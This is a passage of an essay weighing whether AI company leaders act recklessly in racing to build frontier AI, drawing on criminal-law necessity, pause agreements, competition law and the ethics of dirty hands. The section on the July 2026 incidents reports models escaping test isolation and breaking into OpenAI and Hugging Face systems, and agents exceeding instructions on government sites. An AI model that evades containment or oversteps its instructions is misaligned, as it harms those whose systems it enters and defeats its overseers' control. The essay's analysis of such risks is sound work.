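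Mowshowitz also points to a footnote in which Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for leading. A company just behind the leader could still publish its safety research, attract idealistic recruits and lobby for regulation, though it might put pressure on the leader, as the race model suggests. A company well behind would create less pressure but also have less influence. Amodei's argument holds only if the extra influence from leading is worth the extra acceleration, and he gives no estimate of either.

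### A defence that every company can use

Altman did not trust Google to build AI first, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI, Altman's company, to build it more carefully. Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with it and started xAI. There are now more companies in the race, partly because each group thought it would be a better builder than those already at work.

Suppose three founders in turn each believe that their own company would carry a 10 percent risk and that every other company carries 20 percent. Each expects to win half the time and to increase every company's risk by a fifth by entering, so each calculates that entering will reduce the overall risk from 20 percent to 18. The founders could sincerely believe this and be wrong. If their companies are only as careful as the others, the first newcomer raises the risk to 24 percent, the second to 29 and the third to 35.

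One company may really be the most careful, so the defence could be true for that company. But a founder who knows that rivals make the same claim should trust their own judgement less. The founder needs someone with no stake in the company to check the comparison, just as Ben asked independent experts to look for mistakes in his reasoning.

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. If the leading companies had all made this promise, they could have merged their efforts as the technology became dangerous. But each would have had to trust that a rival was careful enough, and many of these companies exist because their founders did not.

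### Necessity and the lesser evil

Criminal law has a defence for people who break the law to prevent something worse, such as by smashing a window to rescue a child from a fire. Building frontier AI is not a crime, so the leaders do not need this defence in court, but its conditions are a useful test of whether the competitor defence works morally.

Section 3.02 of the *Model Penal Code* justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm or evil, provided that the harm is greater than the one the law was trying to prevent. The defence is unavailable where lawmakers have ruled it out. According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm is worse. An AI leader who relied on the same principle could sincerely think that a rival's victory would be worse than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and still be wrong.

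The Code also limits this defence. As *Justification* quotes it, people who were "reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation", or in judging whether their conduct was necessary, can't use the defence against a charge for which that kind of fault is enough. Suppose a farmer recklessly lets a bonfire get out of control, then burns down a neighbour's barn to stop the fire from reaching a village. The farmer could still have a defence to a charge of purposely destroying the barn, but not to one of recklessly destroying it.

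This limit matters especially for AI leaders because recklessness is what critics accuse them of. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 did much to start the commercial race that companies now cite as their reason for continuing. Amodei and other founders of Anthropic had helped build the earlier models that made ChatGPT possible, so they would have a weak claim that others created the emergency. They could reply that Google was already working on AI when OpenAI began, or that they could not have known how fierce the competition would become. The second reply is stronger for someone who joined the field in 2016 than for someone who released a new frontier model in 2025.

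The limit also applies to careless forecasts. A leader who assumed, without trying to find out, that rivals would never slow down could not use necessity as a defense against a charge of recklessness.

Several states are stricter. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* requires the harm to be imminent. The Delaware statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Justification — Choice of evils* requires that the emergency arose "through no fault of the defendant" and that the need to avoid the injury clearly outweighs the reason for the law. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any general version of the defence. Legislators seem wary of letting people decide for themselves when they may do harm for the greater good.

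A dangerous act is also not necessary if a safer alternative would prevent the same harm. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital cannot say she had to use a car with bad brakes if an ambulance was waiting outside. AI companies could stay slightly behind the most advanced developers, slow down on their own or campaign for laws that bind everyone. They could also agree with their rivals to slow down together, which would remove the reason for racing.

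### Whether rivals could have agreed to slow down

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes his answer, "I think so", and Amodei's, "I would prefer that." But Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

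In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Such an agreement would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part, each able to check that the others had stopped. It would also need rules for when a pause begins and ends, and someone to apply them. Anthropic warned that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. It also argued that if it paused alone, another company would become the front-runner.

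Some people doubted that the offer was serious. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed, and that there was no chance of a slowdown because "Elon Musk would never slow down." Three months later Musk publicly supported Amodei's proposal to slow the pace. Musk could support the proposal without slowing down, but his support shows that leaders can be wrong to assume that a particular rival would refuse.

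The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have studied when profit-seeking companies would stop racing without a government to make them. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that can each stop for good, where a disaster would end profits for both. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past a certain level of danger. If each takes long enough to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster comes. They may also do so if each strongly suspects that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. With moderate trust, better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

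A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that can speed up and slow down as often as they like while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, they race. When it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other. When it is high enough, holding back is stable and constant racing is not. Holding back is harder if companies can hide what they have built. This differs from the 2013 race model, where knowing more about rivals was dangerous, because companies in this model can respond to what they see.

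The result is a problem for a leader who uses the competitor defence but believes the danger is very great, because a rival who agreed about the danger would also have a selfish reason to slow down. The defence is strongest when rivals think the danger is imaginary or do not trust anyone else to stop. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Amodei have all said publicly that they favour a slower pace, so the main obstacles between their four companies seem to be trust and the law.

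In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of coming second makes players deploy their systems early, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. But players who race because they expect others to can help cause the race they fear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and so serves a country's or company's own interest less than it appears to.

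Competition law is a more concrete obstacle. Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, American courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether the competitors had a good reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause closely resembles such an agreement. The features that would make the pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an agreement existed. A safety argument might not save it. When an association of engineers claimed that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called that argument a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Act.

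On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relied largely on Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other leaders' replies that day. Amodei had asked in the essay for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, but Altman thought they could begin work without one. Senator Josh Hawley had already told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from competition law.

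The law partly excuses the leaders for not making a private agreement. But the plaintiffs did not object to companies slowing down individually or asking Congress for rules, and Felstead notes that competition law would be little obstacle if a statute required everyone to stop at a certain level of capability. The leaders can fairly say that they asked for government help and Donald Trump refused. That excuse is stronger for companies that lobbied hard for binding limits than for any that welcomed the refusal.

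China is the hardest rival to include in an agreement. American courts cannot enforce an agreement with a Chinese laboratory, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it does not commit either country to slow down or let either check whether the other has slowed down.

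Even without an agreement, competition with China does not justify going as fast as possible. In January Amodei argued that restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. If American companies have such a lead, they could slow down somewhat without letting China get ahead. Their most urgent competition is then with one another, which their own government could regulate.

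The difficulty of reaching an agreement is also a better excuse for 2026 than for earlier years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and Felstead writes that no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. But looking back, Amodei mainly objects that a pause would have achieved little with the models of the time. If so, Anthropic had a good reason not to seek one in 2023, whatever its rivals would have done. Even if he is wrong, he cannot blame them for the lack of an agreement that he did not think worth having.

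## Whether safety measures answer the charge

Companies that cannot agree to slow down together can still take precautions on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ people to reduce the dangers their leaders warn about, and both held back some work in 2026 for safety reasons. A reckless person *disregards* a risk, and it sounds odd to accuse a company of disregarding a risk it puts so much effort into reducing.

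### What counts as disregard

In the *Model Penal Code*, to disregard a risk seems to mean to go ahead in spite of it. The word can't have its everyday meaning of paying no attention, because a reckless person is by definition conscious of the risk. Suppose a man about to play Russian roulette on a stranger swaps his six-chamber revolver for one with ten chambers. He is still reckless if he pulls the trigger, even though he has thought about the danger and cut it from 17 percent to 10.

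Precautions sometimes defeat the charge, as they did for the New York employer who warned workers to keep away from a dangerous pipe. Whether they do depends on how much risk remains and what else the person could have done.

A driver with faulty brakes who turns on her hazard lights has taken a precaution, but it does little to answer a charge of recklessness if she could also have driven at walking pace on empty roads. If she does that too, and sends a friend ahead to warn pedestrians, she has taken every reasonable precaution except staying at home. But she should stay at home if the car could still easily kill someone and she is only going out for milk.

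A large safety budget is a poor answer to the charge of recklessness. A company that cuts the risk of killing everyone from 20 percent to 10 percent has saved 820 million lives in expectation, but it is still imposing a 10 percent risk. The leaders presumably accounted for the safety work they expect to do when they estimated the risk, so they cannot cite that work as evidence that the risk is lower than they said.

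Precautions affect how much blame a leader deserves, because someone who gives up a lot to protect other people probably cares about them. But taking one precaution doesn't excuse omitting another, however much the leader gave up for the first.

### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), only OpenAI's case involved a model escaping from a closed test onto the open internet. In the others, the models already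 had internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

An escape from a closed test is a more alarming sign of what AI can do, but connecting a model to the internet by mistake during a security test is a more ordinary lapse and more clearly the company's fault.

A company has greater obligations after a warning like this, because the warning changes what its leaders can reasonably believe. Suppose that before July a leader thought a laboratory's controls were equally likely to be strong, with a 1 percent chance of an escape each year, or weak, with a 20 percent chance. The leader would then have put the chance of an escape at 10.5 percent a year. After one escape, the leader should be about 95 percent sure that the controls are weak and should put the chance of another escape in the next year at about 19 percent, so carrying on as before would mean accepting nearly twice the risk.

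The company therefore has to find out what went wrong and fix it before doing similar work again. Other companies that run similar tests have had the same warning, so Amodei has good reason to think each should act as if the incident had been its own.

OpenAI responded in early August by pausing some testing of an unreleased model called Astra, which had proved much better at hacking, and on 18 August it announced a pause in some of its training. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

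The pause was partial, and ten days later OpenAI began training the more powerful model that was in the news when Coxon resigned. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards and prepared to release the model.

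In late September, OpenAI paused training again. It had just disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed after tightening security and cutting off internet access during the training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) dates the resumption to 1 October, less than two weeks after the pause began.

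These pauses count in OpenAI's favour. A factory that stops a machine after an accident and restarts it with a guard fitted has responded properly, even if the stop was short. Critics can fairly ask why OpenAI did not cut off internet access in August. But the incidents it disclosed in September dated from the summer, so they do not prove that the August measures failed.

But the pauses mainly dealt with agents that overstep their instructions during training and testing. Altman warned the United Nations about a much larger danger, the loss of control over the future. Pausing for a few weeks to improve security signals concern about that danger but does little to reduce it.

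### Anthropic's delay and its critics

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. Pretraining is the first main stage of training. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

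Amodei also announced in the same essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. After training each new frontier model, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which may matter more than a delay.

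Critics, however, can point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers of a public statement against the company included that decision among their complaints.

A commitment to pause does not make any model safer by itself, and nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model without one. But an advance commitment is useful because a pause is easiest to argue against once it has become expensive. Carla, the executive who found a reason to dismiss every argument against going ahead, would have been safer to trust if she had bound herself beforehand. Anthropic gave up some of that protection when it dropped its commitments, shortly before the danger, by Amodei's account, began to grow much faster.

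The organisers published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and condemn its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

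*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. The signatories also include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster.

The impressive range of signatories is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could sign because Anthropic warns of a danger and races anyway, which looks hypocritical even if the danger isn't real. "Reckless" also describes an attempt to gain power, which is a different complaint from risking everyone's lives. The signatories single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company, so the statement does not imply that its rivals are safer.

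Critics also object that Anthropic kept raising money. Its share sale brought in a record $81 billion. That money can pay for safety research as easily as for more powerful models, but new shareholders will expect the company to grow, which may make the next delay harder.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. The rise makes the delay look like less of a sacrifice, and so weaker evidence of how much the company would give up for safety. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and investors' approval does not make a precaution less effective.

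### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with a company's lead over its rivals, while the forecasters were estimating how much time the world gains.

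The estimate comes from a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The group used it to work out how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if Anthropic delayed the training run. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can presumably use the six weeks to find better methods, so the later run should produce a more capable model than the earlier one would have.

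Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The group's forecasts also cover a wide range of possibilities, and there is no earlier case of AI taking over AI research to check them against.

A more important limit is that the figure measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how safe the systems will be. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, the delay could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The purpose Amodei gave for the delay was closer to this.

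The 14-day wait may add up to a longer delay because it would apply to every new frontier model. Häggström assumed that Claude would reach a critical level of capability after six more generations, which gives 84 days of waiting in total. The real delay is probably shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

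| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

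The two sources agree fairly well, but they are not independent because both rely on the same model. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods also assume that companies observe those periods the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

These delays are all far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. If a year of extra safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9 percent, three days would cut it to about 9.99 percent. Gould and Bostock make a similar criticism, which is strong because it relies on Amodei's own view of how much time researchers need.

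Amodei called the 14-day wait a "first small step", and one company cannot give the world an extra year on its own. But he also proposed a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic could have adopted that period immediately. Doing so would have lost it some of its lead, so whether it should have waited longer depends partly on how much good the lead does.

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic needs to stop altogether. He imagines someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but after reading the details he thought 85 was more accurate.

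The comparison assumes the driver cannot see the edge at any speed. Amodei thinks slowing down helps researchers see the risks, because they can study current models before building more dangerous ones. If he is right, a driver going slowly enough might stop in time. But that supports driving slowly enough to stop within the distance she can see, and gives little support to driving at 85.

### Amodei's promise to stop

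Amodei's broader reply is that the risk depends on how people build AI. The same is true of many dangerous activities. The death rate in surgery, for example, depends partly on whether surgeons wash their hands.

A surgeon, however, knows that washing hands works. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems. But he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful building will be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

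OpenAI has been frank that the field is far from being able to prove a system safe. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument like those used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

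Amodei's reply is correct as far as it goes, but it implies that the companies are responsible for the level of risk. If their choices determine the risk, they need to show that they have made the right ones, and nobody yet knows how to show that for a superintelligence.

He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That condition would be very hard to meet, because almost any failure is compatible with believing that someone could eventually succeed. If a model deceived its testers, researchers could conclude that they needed better tests, and they could conclude the same if it deceived them again a year later. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence did not meet the condition, since a problem can be unsolved without being impossible.

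A more useful promise would be to stop unless the company could show that its *next* model was safe enough. Aircraft makers already work under a rule like this. Regulators can keep a new airliner on the ground without proving that safe flight is impossible. Anthropic could also say in advance what would make it stop, such as a model that kept hiding its objectives after the best available training, or outside evaluators concluding that their tests could no longer detect deception.

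Someone also has to decide whether the condition has been met, and Amodei's statement that "we would stop" leaves that decision to Anthropic. Companies can also change the rules they write for themselves. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as it found that Astra might have reached the critical level. The new version may have been stricter, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

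Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. This sensible rule would disqualify Amodei and his co-founders from judging whether Anthropic should stop. Better-placed judges exist, since in October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

METR's first experience of this access shows that outsiders can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, but readers have to take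 METR's word for much of what it found.

If METR concluded that Anthropic could not make its next model safe, it could publish that finding, but Anthropic's leaders would still decide whether to train the model.

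## Dirty hands and what remains owed

Suppose METR and every other outside judge rightly came to agree with Anthropic that a less careful rival would have built the same system, that the precautions were as good as anyone could manage, and that the company's work made the world safer than it would otherwise have been. The competitor defence would then defeat the charge of recklessness, because the risk was justified. But the company would still have endangered 8 billion people without asking them, and might owe them something for that.

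Philosophers say that someone has *dirty hands* when they do wrong in the course of doing what is right, all things considered. A *moral remainder* is what that person still owes or should feel afterwards, such as regret, an apology or repair.

### The corrupt bargain and the ticking bomb

The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. The American political theorist Michael Walzer made it the name of a philosophical problem in *Political Action* (1973). In the first of his two examples, a decent candidate is running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he needs the help of a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who controls votes and wants a say in who gets the contracts to build schools. Walzer thinks the candidate's supporters should hope that he makes the deal, and should want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it.

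In the second example, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war. He goes to the colony's capital to negotiate and learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong, and said so throughout his campaign, but he orders his officials to torture the man.

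Walzer thinks both politicians do the right thing and are still guilty. By guilt he means more than the sadness a soldier might feel after killing someone in a just war, because that soldier has done nothing wrong. He finds the same mixture in Hamlet's line "I must be cruel only to be kind." The word "must" is an excuse and the kindness is a justification, but Hamlet still admits that he is being cruel.

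Walzer then compares three ideas of what should happen to such a person. Machiavelli's ruler does terrible things and, if he succeeds, wins power and glory. Machiavelli does not say what the ruler thinks of himself. The hero described by the German sociologist Max Weber gives up his soul to do what politics requires, and suffers for it from then on. In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian revolutionaries commit murder and then go willingly to their own execution, which ends their guilt.

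Walzer likes Camus's version best because it makes people think about what penalty would fit the crime, whereas Weber's hero decides for himself how much to suffer. The difficulty with Camus's version is that politicians with dirty hands rarely face anyone with the power to punish them.

In 2002, Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, told his officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture to find out where he was holding an 11-year-old boy (Eggert, 2023, *Dirty Hands Defended*). The boy was already dead. A court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine, and another court later awarded the kidnapper €3,000 in compensation. This is not a pure case of dirty hands, because the courts did not accept that the threat was justified, but they condemned what Daschner did without treating him as a villain.

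### Does the lesser evil leave a wrong behind?

Many philosophers think Walzer's idea is confused, because an act cannot be both right and wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Kai Nielsen argued in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) that people who take horrible measures to prevent something worse are not guilty of moral crimes. He thought that someone who has to choose between two evils should choose the lesser one, and does nothing wrong by choosing it. A decent person will probably still feel guilty, but that feeling does not show that they did wrong.

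This is convincing when the person who suffers also benefits. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life may feel terrible about it, but doesn't owe the patient an apology. It is less convincing when one person suffers for the sake of others. In Eggert's example, someone turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Saving the five may justify killing the one, but it does not remove that person's right not to be killed. The person who turned the trolley may therefore owe an apology and some attempt at repair.

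The philosopher Michael Stocker defended dirty hands in a similar way in *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life* (1989). He argued that people count the badness of such an act twice, first when deciding what to do, when other considerations outweigh it, and again when they look back on the act, when nothing outweighs it. Stocker thought this was a normal part of moral life rather than a paradox.

The two sides may disagree more about wording than about what people should do. Someone who takes a stranger's medicine in an emergency ought to replace it. Nielsen could accept that and still deny that taking it was wrong.

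There is also a practical reason to want leaders to feel the moral weight of what they do. In *Politics and Moral Character*, Bernard Williams pointed out that the correct answer to a political problem can still involve doing something very disagreeable. He thought that only politicians who are reluctant to do such things when necessary have much chance of not doing them when unnecessary.

Williams also described a feeling he called *agent-regret*. His example was a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something a bystander does not, because he was the one who killed the child. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond to such a person without blaming him. Agent-regret differs from dirty hands because the driver did nothing wrong and did not choose to kill anyone.

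Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has expressed something close to agent-regret. When he left Google in 2023, he said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. After winning a Nobel Prize the next year, he said that he did not feel guilty, because he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but that he worried about how it would turn out. It is reasonable for Hinton to feel this way about research he did decades before he thought it dangerous, but the same attitude is less suitable for leaders who believed in the danger before they started.

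### Who is wronged if everyone is safer

The case of a careful AI company differs from Walzer's examples in a way that helps Nielsen. The tortured prisoner gains nothing from his torture, but if the competitor defence is right, the company reduces the risk to everyone, including Ms Smith, the farmer in Malawi. In the earlier example of two companies racing to build the first dangerous system, the careful company's entry cut the risk from 20 percent to 15, as long as neither company hurried. It is therefore hard to say whom the company has wronged.

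The improvement does hide some harm. Suppose that whether one system would fail has no bearing on whether the other would. The careful company prevents a catastrophe if it wins the race, its own system works and its rival's would have failed. It causes one if it wins, its own system fails and its rival's would have worked:

prevented: 0.5 × 90% × 20% = 9%

caused: 0.5 × 10% × 80% = 4%

The difference is the five-point improvement, but the company still has a 4 percent chance of killing people who would have lived if it had never existed.

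That alone may not be a wrong, because surgeons also kill some patients who would have survived without an operation. But surgeons ask first, and one who operates on an awake patient without asking her wrongs her even if the operation improves her chances and goes well. A careful AI company is in a similar position if it could have sought the public's agreement, at least through governments, but went ahead without it.

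If this is the wrong that remains, then more than remorse, the company owes people an explanation of the decision it made for them and a say in the next one.

### A different charge from recklessness

Anyone who says that a leader has dirty hands for training a model gives up the fourth step of the case for recklessness, because they accept that the risk was justified. They think the leader was right to train the model but must answer for it. Calling the leader reckless for training the model means that the leader should not have trained it, so nobody can fairly make both charges about the same choice.

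A critic who is unsure about the competitor defence can say that the leader was reckless if the defence fails and has dirty hands if it succeeds. Both charges can also apply to the same leader, for different choices. The farmer with the runaway bonfire was reckless about the fire, but got his hands dirty by burning down the barn to stop it. Similarly, a founder might have been reckless in helping to start the AI race but right to stay in it later.

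So an executive who admitted to having dirty hands would not be confessing to recklessness. The admission would sound humble, but it would include the claim that the company was right to go ahead, which is what its critics dispute.

A good outcome would not settle the matter either. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty suggested that leaders who do terrible things can stop feeling guilty if they get the results they hoped for. Walzer replied that "history has no powers of absolution", although the victims might forgive. He also thought that a gambler's anxiety about the result "is of no great moral interest". An AI leader who is terrified that the technology will go wrong is anxious about the result, which is different from recognising that other people had a claim not to be part of the gamble.

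### Executives without a mandate

Walzer asked why people judge politicians more harshly than "other entrepreneurs", who also hustle and lie. Part of his answer was that a politician claims to act for all of us and in our name. The candidate who deals with the ward boss has supporters who want him to win, and voters can remove him if they dislike what he does.

The public did not elect Sam Altman or Dario Amodei and cannot vote them out. Even a company's own board may find it hard to remove its chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within a week.

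The lack of a mandate weakens the claim that an executive had no choice. Walzer thinks a politician should sometimes get his hands dirty, because by refusing he may fail in the duties of his office. Amodei began his career as a biologist and writes that he was haunted by the question of whether to work in AI at all. He would not have failed in any public duty by staying in biology.

Executives also stand to gain more money than most politicians do. Walzer accepted that politicians serve themselves as well as the public, since success brings them power and glory. Personal gain is therefore compatible with dirty hands, but it makes a plea of necessity harder to trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

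The peace politician in Walzer's second example had always opposed the war and was not responsible for it. Amodei and Altman helped start the race they now cite, so unlike him, they cannot say they inherited the whole problem.

Despite these differences, people outside politics can also have dirty hands. Stocker thought the problem arises in ordinary life, and an executive can plainly face a choice between two evils. But the differences do affect who should compensate the victims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen de Wijze argues that democratic citizens should help compensate the victims of their leaders' dirty-handed decisions, perhaps through higher taxes, because the leaders acted for them. The public never asked AI companies to act for it in this way, so the companies should pay the compensation themselves.

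A company might prefer to say that its rivals had dirtied its hands. Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist, uses the term "spattered hands" for aid agencies that feed people in refugee camps, knowing that armed groups will exploit some of the aid. The agencies contribute to harm that other people do. The term fits an AI company whose model helps a criminal despite good safeguards, but not a company that loses control of its own model, because the model can then do harm without anyone else misusing it.

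### What a company would still owe

A company that took the idea of a moral remainder seriously would start by admitting both that AI is dangerous and that the company has wronged people. Besides warning that "AI could kill everyone," which is a claim about the technology, it would say of its own conduct, "We have put you in danger without asking you, and you are entitled to object."

Amodei has come closer to the second kind of statement than most leaders. He has said the industry lied about the risks and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. But unlike mistakes, the acts that give people dirty hands are ones they would choose again. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and he has not presented the strategy itself as a wrong to the people it endangers.

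This kind of admission is easy to avoid when many companies share the danger. Some firing squads give a few soldiers blank cartridges so that none of them knows who fired a fatal shot. Walzer thought this was a kindness to soldiers who believe the execution is right. But a soldier who believes the prisoner is innocent and takes comfort from the blanks does not take that belief seriously. Much the same is true of an executive who thinks the race is wrong but takes comfort from the likelihood that another company's model will cause the disaster.

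The company would also owe repair. The clearest victims so far are the organisations whose systems AI models broke into during the summer of 2026, and anyone whose personal information the models accessed. Whatever compensation the law requires, the companies owe them a full account of what happened and help repairing the damage. Making up for the wider risk is harder, because the company has to do it before any catastrophe, by making people safer.

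The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who plead necessity should try to change the circumstances that forced them to do wrong, and that if they don't, their plea "should ring hollow". For example, a politician who has to continue an unjust war for a few months to end it safely should afterwards change the policies that led to it. For AI companies, this would mean working for binding rules that end the race.

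Amodei's record on this point is fairly good. In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and that would bind Anthropic too. Altman's record is more mixed, because he has argued both for and against requiring government approval.

Giving up some of the gains would show that a company was not using necessity as a cover for profit. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He wrote in his January essay that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That is a large sacrifice by most standards, though a founder who owned 1 percent of a company worth $2 trillion would still keep $4 billion. He presented the pledge as a response to inequality, not as something the founders owed for putting people at risk. If it were meant as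 repair, the people at risk should have some say in where the money goes.

Finally, the company would have to accept outside judgment, because Walzer objected that Weber's hero sets his own penalty. Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, and Amodei has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who work beside much better-paid Anthropic staff to end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the one the energy company Enron had with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop a huge fraud.

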